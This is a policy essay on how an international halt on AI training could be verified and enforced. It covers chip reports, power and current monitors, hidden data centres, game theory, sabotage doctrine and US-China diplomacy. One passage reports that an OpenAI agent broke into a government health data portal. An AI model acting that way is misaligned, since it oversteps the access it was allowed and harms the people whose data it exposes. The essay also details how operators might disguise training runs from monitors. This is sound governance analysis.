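Once inspectors can enter a site, they have several ways to find out whether it is training models or only running them.

| Method | What the inspector sees | What it can prove | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from the chips | Signed records of the code, data and models used | Nearly everything a chip did, if its security holds | Models and data, if the encryption fails | Features exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
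| Network taps | Data passing between chips or leaving the site | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Parts of models and customers' data | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| A current probe on each chip | Rapid changes in electric current | Whether the chip does only the declared kinds of work | How busy the chip is and what kind of work it does | Tests on single chips |
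| A power meter for the site | Total power, several times a second | Whether a large training run is probably under way | How busy the site is | Simulations |
| Re-running samples | Declared code, data and saved results | Whether the declared work took place | The developer's most valuable secrets, unless a sealed computer does the checking | Partly developed |

Chip reports are closest to Shavit's original idea and could eventually have the smallest margin of error. They depend on *secure boot*, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record the chip's work and sign the record.

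Both governments would have to trust the chip, however, and the record of hardware security is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Baker and colleagues also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Owners usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and one study estimated that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

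*Beyond Training* (2026) is more optimistic about narrower reports, which prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. It estimates that companies could meet a requirement for such reports within two or three years, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents the feature in its products. But that estimate concerns a regulator supervising companies, and a government that helps its companies cheat would have far more money and physical access to the chips.

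Monitoring AI chips with separate devices avoids the need to trust the chips themselves. A network tap could copy a random sample of the data passing between the chips, and software would compare it with the declared work. Tapping all of this traffic would require manufacturers to redesign equipment that sits next to the chips, and owners to share any encryption keys. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the data centre's connection to the outside world. This would provide raw evidence of what the site is doing, but inspectors would still have to check it against the declarations.

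### Power meters and current probes

In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second. The site's power consumption rises and falls with this cycle. Inference has no comparable rhythm, because the mix of customers' requests keeps changing.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that could follow the rhythm of AI training in a datacentre's power use, even when that rhythm drifted. When operators did not try to hide training runs, the method detected at least 96% of them from five minutes of data. Its false-alarm rate was 1%, which would mean about three false alarms a day at every compliant site.

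An operator who knew how the detector worked could hide up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, inspectors would still catch at least 87% of training runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, hiding a run also increased the compute needed to train a model to the same standard by 93–267%, so a run that would normally last 100 days would take 193 to 367 days on the same chips.

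The power data came from a mathematical model rather than a real data centre, so these rates could be too optimistic. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm, and the method doesn't cover training in which the chips don't work in step.

A probe on each chip gives much more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used examples to teach software to recognise AI training. The software was 97% accurate on families of models it hadn't seen, but it detected only 48–88% of one kind of disguised training until they added a second test.

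Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an approach that Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart had described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors record the permitted work on the operator's own chips and investigate anything that looks different, so they don't have to predict how someone might cheat. On one Nvidia H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

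At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or three a second. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when thousands of chips raised one at nearly the same moment, as would be expected if a large training run began. This would work unless something innocent, such as a software update, affected all the chips at once.

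The method's main weakness is the initial recording. If the operator runs forbidden training while inspectors record the permitted work, the monitor can learn to accept that training and will later miss it without any sign of a fault. Inspectors therefore need to control what the chips run during the recording, but they want the probe because they can't see what the chips are running. Kimpson also used a model with only 168 million weights, far smaller than a frontier model, and didn't test an operator who kept adapting to the monitor.

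To enforce a cap in FLOP, inspectors need to know how much training took place, as well as whether any did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on the hidden computation that a given power record allows, but leaves open how tightly such measurements can limit that computation.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. Suppose a developer saves its model at 10,000 points during training. The inspectors choose 60 of the intervals between saves at random, rerun the training from the saved model at the start of each, and check whether they get roughly the same result as the developer. This uses 0.6% of the original compute. If the records for 5% of the intervals are false, the inspectors have a 95% chance of choosing at least one of those intervals.

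This assumes that a false interval will fail the test. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might fabricate a record that passes, and researchers haven't finished the extra tests that would prevent this.

Re-running also can't detect work that the developer never declared. To find it, inspectors would have to compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and the inspectors can account for 90% of their use over 30 days. The remaining 10% could supply about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow for any single training run. Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error, but this treaty can't tolerate one.

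The developer's code, data and weights are also what a competitor would most like to steal. Baker and colleagues propose putting them in a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting government would supply and operate the computers, so it could trust the results. The host government would control everything that left the building, perhaps allowing out only the word "pass" or "fail". Inspectors could also use the cluster to test what the trained models can do, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work lists as useful to know.

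In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a data centre that both sides have verified, along with simple checking devices in ordinary data centres. They conclude that governments couldn't verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that such tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets.

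A one-word answer protects secrets well but does little to settle a dispute. If the cluster reported "fail", the host would probably blame the test, and inspectors would need more detail to show that the result was right. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually investigate inside the cluster, since their memories could be erased afterwards. Governments would then have to trust the auditors' judgement, which seems difficult when the treaty exists because people don't trust advanced AI.

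### Searching for hidden data centres

These devices help only if inspectors know that a site exists. Satellite images can show a large building with unusual cooling, and suppliers' records can show who bought specialised equipment. Either could justify an inspection, even without proving that the building contains AI chips.

Employees of AI projects may be the best source of evidence that a state is breaking the rules. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially read some of their employer's declarations so that they could recognise a lie. Inspectors would meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence the employees, and could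 offer rewards for reports.

Interviews can also expose inconsistencies that nobody meant to reveal. Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's cooperation, but they may be unwilling to show third countries their evidence. Governments could use all of these methods now. It is unclear how well the methods would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a secret project needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

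Methods that each have a small chance of exposing a hidden data centre could have a large chance together. Suppose, using invented figures, that satellites, suppliers' records, intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers each have a 10% chance per year of exposing one. If these chances are independent, the chance of discovery is 41% in the first year (1 − 0.9⁵) and 93% over five years (1 − 0.9²⁵).

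The methods probably aren't independent, because a government that keeps its suppliers quiet is likely to keep its staff quiet too. Suppose half of all hidden sites are careless, so that each method has an 18% chance per year of exposing them, and the other half are careful, with a 2% chance per method. The average is still 10%, but the combined chances are lower:

| Chance of discovery within | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
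|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent methods | 41% | 79% | 93% |
| Half the sites careless, half careful | 36% | 61% | 69% |
| All five methods depend on the same clue | 10% | 27% | 41% |

A careful site has a 40% chance of being discovered within five years. Adding a sixth detection method that the site's owners could defeat as well as the others would raise this to 45%. Adding one that kept its full 10% yearly chance of finding the site, perhaps because it tracked chips from the factory, would raise it to 64%. Inspectors should therefore look for methods that fail for different reasons, even if each one is mediocre.

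On Fithian's figures, a group with 10,000 hidden chips would also need roughly three to five years to repeat Astra's training run with today's methods. In the mixed case, it would have a 39% chance of staying hidden for three years. Those odds might be low enough to deter a cautious government, but they wouldn't reassure its rivals much.

### Looking for forbidden research

A small research project needs no data centre, so inspectors would mostly rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find one. Scher and colleagues add that if inspectors found an unapproved algorithm in a permitted training run at a monitored site, they would have evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. This check wouldn't catch researchers who kept their discovery for a hidden site.

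More reliable lie detectors would make interviews more informative, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. If AI takes over engineering work and leaves fewer people to question, one option they suggest is to require developers to train the AI systems doing that work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating government could remove that training, but it would need people to do so, and one of them might reveal what it had done.

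### Small sites, military sites and sensors that might spy

Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The draft treaty's limit outside monitored sites is 16 chips, so enforcing it would require much finer checks than most of these methods provide.

Suppose someone divides 10,000 chips among 625 sites, 16 per site. If each site has an independent 1% chance of being discovered per year, inspectors are almost certain to find at least one within a year. But on average they will find only about six, leaving 99% of the chips running. Finding the first site is valuable mainly if it leads inspectors to the others, for example through a shared supplier or network.

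Harack and colleagues assume that people will be able to train large models across many locations with little loss of efficiency, so they conclude that inspectors must cover small data centres too. If training worked on thousands of consumer devices, chip reports and sensors would no longer be enough, and inspectors would depend mostly on human sources.

Military sites are difficult to inspect because an army may have legitimate secrets in the same building as its AI chips and won't want foreign inspectors near them. Governments could avoid some of this problem by keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites. Where they can't, a sealed computer could check the chips' work without revealing it to inspectors. Harack and colleagues think detailed rules for AI inside weapons would still be hard to verify after five years of effort.

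A host may fear that a foreign monitoring sensor is designed for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, public design and take apart a random sample of the devices. They estimate that precise monitoring might require one device per chip, or millions in total. One per rack of computers would be cheaper but less accurate.

Barnett suggests that governments that don't trust any of these methods could give each other full access to everything their chips run, or switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it. Switching chips off is easy to check and reveals very little, but the owner loses the benefits of using them. It may still be reasonable for a small number of chips at the most sensitive sites.

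### What governments could try now

Baker and colleagues report one pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations. They used *confidential computing*, a hardware feature that lets people run an agreed program on each other's data without seeing the data. The pilot is encouraging for protecting commercial secrets, but the participants cooperated, so it doesn't show that the technology would resist a hostile government.

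A useful next pilot would put a power meter on a real data centre whose owner had agreed to share the chips' own records. Kimpson and colleagues say their claims about external meters remain predictions until someone takes both measurements at once. Another team could then try to hide a training run from the meter. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends such exercises, in which people look for ways to evade the checks before a government does. Whistleblower channels and trial inspections could start at the same time, since they need no new technology.

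Governments would need to spend much more on technical methods of checking compliance than funders have so far. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on devices that check how chips are used, and expected another $2–10 million for related hardware after announcements in 2025. They want the best experts to try to break each design before anyone manufactures it in large numbers, because replacing millions of insecure chips would cost thousands of times as much as these grants.

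## Holdouts, enforcement and political support

With better inspections, governments would learn sooner whether a rival was cheating, but a halt lasts only if each government expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. Governments also have to want a halt, and by December 2026 neither the United States nor China had proposed one.

### Why both sides race

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI companies or race for superintelligence. The invented numbers below show how much each government values each outcome.

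| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

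Inspections and penalties can change the result. If A races secretly while B restrains, and B has a chance *p* of catching A and imposing a penalty *L*, racing is worth 4 − *p* × *L* to A on average. A does better by restraining if *p* × *L* is more than 1. The penalty therefore has to exceed 2 when the chance of detection is 50%, but when the chance is 10% it has to exceed 10, which is two and a half times the value of winning the race.

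If B responds to cheating by racing too, A's payoff falls from 4 to 1, so the end of the treaty is itself a penalty. A detection chance above one in three would then deter A without any sanctions, provided that B found out in time to catch up. In the earlier example, inspectors had a 40% chance of finding a carefully hidden data centre within five years, but the same assumptions give only a 26% chance within three. Inspections would therefore deter a project that needed five years but not one that needed three.

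Fear of the technology could deter A from racing, just as fear of inspectors could. Suppose A's leader thinks that racing alone carries a 10% chance of losing control of the AI, and values that outcome at −10. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, which is less than 3, even if nobody would ever catch A. With these numbers, any risk above about 7% brings the value below 3. Scher and colleagues rely on this effect when they predict that leaders who understood the danger would find the political will to act.

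Even then, each government has to believe that the other will restrain. If *p* × *L* is 2, racing alone is worth only 2, so A should restrain if B does. But if B races, the treaty collapses, nobody collects penalties, and A is again better off racing. A should restrain only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections therefore help honest governments too, by giving them a reason to keep restraining.

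### If one country slows first

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt would gain about six months, but this depends on how quickly Chinese companies could catch up without new American models to learn from. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that China was about six to seven months behind the United States, but that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow American ones.

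The analysis takes its larger figure mainly from the Institute for Progress. Leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, which should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese companies close about half of that gap through *distillation*, which means training a model on a better one's answers. ChinaTalk suggests that being behind may help even more than this, because a company that waits a few months can buy the same training data for much less, copy proven methods or steal secrets.

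If the United States leads by seven months and halves its pace for a year while China makes a full year's progress, the American lead shrinks to one month. If having fewer new models to copy slows China by a quarter, the lead shrinks only to four months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back from the public for longer might not reduce the lead at all, because Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from them.

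This is a better argument for slowing down than for stopping. During a complete halt, Chinese companies could keep learning from the American models already released until they matched them, so catching up may still take about six months. They would have to advance without a leader only after that. The AI Futures Project's estimate of roughly a year falls between ChinaTalk's two figures.

The averages may also understate how close China is to the United States in the most dangerous abilities. ChinaTalk finds that the gap is smallest in programming by agents, a skill an AI system needs to do AI research or break into computers. American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%. But users can still see a programming agent's actions, and Chinese developers can learn from those actions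 and test the resulting code themselves.

The Trump administration opposes slowing first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that keeping American companies in the lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead helps a country find and fix its own weaknesses before a rival can exploit them, but it protects much less against the leading company losing control of its own system.

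### From export controls to sabotage

A country that openly refuses to join a halt doesn't need to hide anything, so inspections can't stop it. If the benefits of membership didn't persuade it and a lack of chips didn't stop it, the coalition proposed by Scher and colleagues would turn to diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. If the country still kept working towards superintelligence, coalition members could disrupt the project.

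Denying chips would probably work well against most countries, because they can't make advanced ones. China is a harder case, and the United States is already using export controls against it for a different purpose, to stay ahead. AsiaOne reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, and that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress* lists proposed additions to the annual defence bill, such as tracking licensed chips and coordinating controls on chip-making equipment with allies.

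Governments could use the same licences and tracking systems to enforce a treaty. But controls meant to keep China behind also give it a reason to stop depending on foreign chips. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If China catches up, the United States will lose one of its best ways to enforce a halt. China would see the controls differently if a treaty promised to relax them in return for inspections.

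Sanctions have a similar weakness against great powers, because they also hurt the countries that impose them. A coalition could cut a small economy off from most of its trade, but the United States and China would each seriously harm themselves by doing that to the other. In the game, *L* is large for a small country and much smaller for a superpower, unless its rival is willing to threaten something worse than sanctions.

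Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) describe such a threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building.

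The three authors argue that superpowers are already in roughly this position, since data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. No government has to sign anything or trust its rival. To make the arrangement more stable, they recommend that governments state which projects would provoke which responses, build large data centres away from cities, and let each other see some of what those centres do.

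Sabotage could start a war. A nuclear power can wait until missiles are in the air before it retaliates, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival finishes training, when it may not know what the project is for. Suppose 1 in 50 large training runs is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies flag 90% of the real bids and 5% of the harmless runs. Out of 50 runs, they would flag an average of 0.9 real bids and 2.45 harmless runs. If a government attacked every flagged project, almost three quarters of its attacks would hit harmless ones.

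The victim of a mistaken attack might retaliate, even if the attacker explained itself. It would also have reason to put its next data centre underground or spread the work across many sites, which would make the next crisis harder to judge. Sabotage can only delay development, because developers can restart a damaged training run, and bombing a data centre doesn't destroy a finished model if someone has kept a copy elsewhere.

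A treaty would reduce these problems but not remove them. If both governments had agreed on a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, an unexplained run far above it would be much better evidence of bad intent than a secret run is today. Inspectors could also ask for an explanation before anyone considered an attack. MAIM therefore seems more useful as a last resort to back up an agreement than as a substitute for one. Even then, an attack by one nuclear power on another's territory could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty exists to prevent.

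### Would a halt help authoritarian governments?

A global halt requires governments to know where powerful computers are, what people run on them and what AI researchers are working on. Critics worry that governments could use this knowledge against political opponents, or use a research ban to silence scientists they dislike. The worry is especially serious because China's government would be one of the two with a veto in the proposed treaty.

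Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse their plan, but think the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight. They could gain enough economic and military power to make their rule permanent. A halt would give societies time to decide how to govern such a technology before it exists. Scher and colleagues would limit abuse by keeping each authority's powers narrow, sharing some controls among several countries and requiring transparency. They add that the American government already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts nuclear publications and conducts extensive surveillance.

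The comparison is convincing to people who expect superintelligence within a few years, but those who think it is fifty years away, or impossible, would see little justification for new government powers. The existing surveillance also won't reassure the many people who think governments have already abused it. A halt on training wouldn't stop a government from using today's models to censor its citizens.

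Controls may have to be more intrusive if governments introduce them later. Registering data centres with thousands of chips and interviewing several thousand specialists would affect few people. If training methods improved until ordinary computers could produce dangerous AI, enforcement would require watching almost everyone, which Scher and colleagues themselves consider wrong. People who care mainly about liberty therefore have some reason to prefer an early halt to a late one, but also to demand that the powers expire if governments stop using them for their original purpose.

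### Where the two largest powers stand

The American government opposes binding limits. In September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A company that broke its promises would face bad publicity but no legal penalty under the accord.

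Trump repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the speech, which The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes at length, he called AI "almost completely good" but said people had to manage its "bad elements" carefully. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so his remarks don't make clear what he thinks of a ban on systems that outclass humans.

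Xi Jinping speaks much more warmly about international cooperation, but he mainly wants more countries to have AI. In July he warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and encouraged countries to use open-source models. He later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of large developing economies. Open-source sharing is compatible with safety standards, but it would make a halt harder to enforce because nobody can recall published models.

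The two governments have nevertheless talked more about AI in 2026 than before.

| Meeting in 2026 | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI | What it would discuss |
| Washington, September | To hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents to report, and how quickly |
| Shenzhen, November | That people should be involved in any major military action, according to Bessent | What counts as major, and how either side would check |

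These agreements remain vague. In the September texts, the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The November understanding on military AI doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, described in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, that people must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

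Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of the US-China AI dialogue in September, and the two sides scheduled the next for 27 November, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi are also due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will have to divide their attention between AI and tariffs.

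The planned US-China AI incident channel could be useful soon. Australia says an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal, and a similar break-in at a Chinese or American agency could look like a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other and assign technical staff to do it. The United States has no such federal rule, so its officials might learn about an incident too late to warn anyone.

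None of these agreements limits what a company may train. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. Still, the staged version of Scher and colleagues' plan begins with this sort of confidence-building. Agreeing on what counts as a serious incident would give officials some practice for the much harder job of defining a forbidden training run.

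### The United Nations and national parliaments

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in 2023 that he favoured an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments have so far agreed on something much weaker. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI and a yearly meeting on how to govern it, but neither can inspect a data centre or forbid anything.

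An international agency would give smaller countries a voice, and its inspectors might seem more neutral than American or Chinese ones. But those countries would still depend on the United States and China, because either could veto sanctions if the agency found a violation and needed the Security Council to impose them.

Campaigners have had more success with individual legislators. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, and Alex Sobel has since introduced a bill in Parliament proposing a ban. Campaigners are making a similar case to members of Canada's Parliament. Neither country could stop superintelligence alone, but both are close American allies and could press for a treaty or help write one.

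In the United States, demands have become more urgent since the midterm elections. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, saying this "can't wait until 2027". She was responding to an essay Wang published on 22 November, in which he doubts that people could stay in control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. Wang urged AI researchers to leave their "default path", a weaker demand than Ansari's call for a ban.

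Employees of AI companies have added their own appeal in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They can't commit their employers to anything, but they may have influence out of proportion to their numbers. Scher and colleagues estimate that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so a company could struggle to replace a large group of employees who refused to work on a project.

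### What voters say they want

Polls show broad support for caution, but their questions differ importantly. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% of Americans thought that superhuman AI should either wait until it is proven safe and controllable or never be developed. Both groups oppose developing it now, but they would disagree once scientists said they had a safe design.

In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Gallup (2025) found that 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Someone could choose the first answer out of worry about their medical records, without having any opinion about superintelligence. Most respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries,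 which suggests that support for slowing down could fall if China seemed likely to take the lead.

A better poll would test whether people would accept a treaty's drawbacks, such as Chinese inspectors in American data centres or a ten-year wait for better medical AI. Current results show that politicians could safely support stricter rules, but they provide little evidence about whether a halt would remain popular for decades.

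### The case against a ban

Yann LeCun compares banning superintelligence today with banning jet engines in 1920. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so a regulator in 1920 would have known nothing about how jets might fail. Engineers made jets extremely reliable by building them, studying their failures and improving the design. LeCun also thinks today's language models can't lead to human-level intelligence, so a ban based on their faults might forbid the wrong thing.

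LeCun's argument is stronger against the draft treaty than against a ban on superintelligence alone. If language models are a dead end, a law that forbids only superintelligence would have little effect for now. The treaty would stop most large training runs immediately. Scher and colleagues say its research restrictions might later cover other approaches if they seemed likely to produce superintelligence, and LeCun thinks researchers should be exploring those approaches.

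The comparison is weaker where it assumes that people can learn from accidents. Engineers can redesign an engine after a plane crash, which kills at most a few hundred people, but losing control of a superintelligence might leave nobody to redesign it. LeCun's supporters can reply that smaller failures will come first, as they did in 2026, and that developers will learn from them. This seems right for leaky test environments, but nobody knows whether fixing today's failures will teach developers how to control a much more capable system.

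In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. They distinguish between *nonproliferation*, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, and *resilience*, which prepares society to cope when someone misuses it. For example, banks can block suspicious payments whether or not a criminal used AI, and companies that sell DNA can screen their orders.

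Narayanan and Kapoor consider nonproliferation brittle. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so the controls have to become more intrusive to remain as effective. The controls also concentrate AI in a few companies and governments, whose mistakes would then affect everyone. If the controls failed, a society that had relied on them would have few other defences. Resilience is useful even if forecasts about AI are wrong, whereas a halt would be an enormous waste if superintelligence proved far away or easy to control.

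Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, probably including biological ones, are much easier to carry out than to defend against. Even when defenders should win eventually, they may be too slow. If an AI system finds a flaw in hospital software in one day and hospitals take 60 days to install the fix, attackers have almost two months to exploit it. They also think a superintelligence could invent weapons that nobody has prepared for. They call it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one such technology would be too hard to defend against, but don't show how they reached that conclusion.

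Much of this disagreement is about whether AI will remain a tool that people use. If it does, resilience deals with most of the dangers at a lower cost, and a worldwide halt is hard to justify. But resilience measures such as faster repairs and better screening would do far less against a superintelligence that could anticipate them. Governments can start on resilience before settling this disagreement, because criminals can already misuse existing models, and even the draft treaty would leave those models in use.
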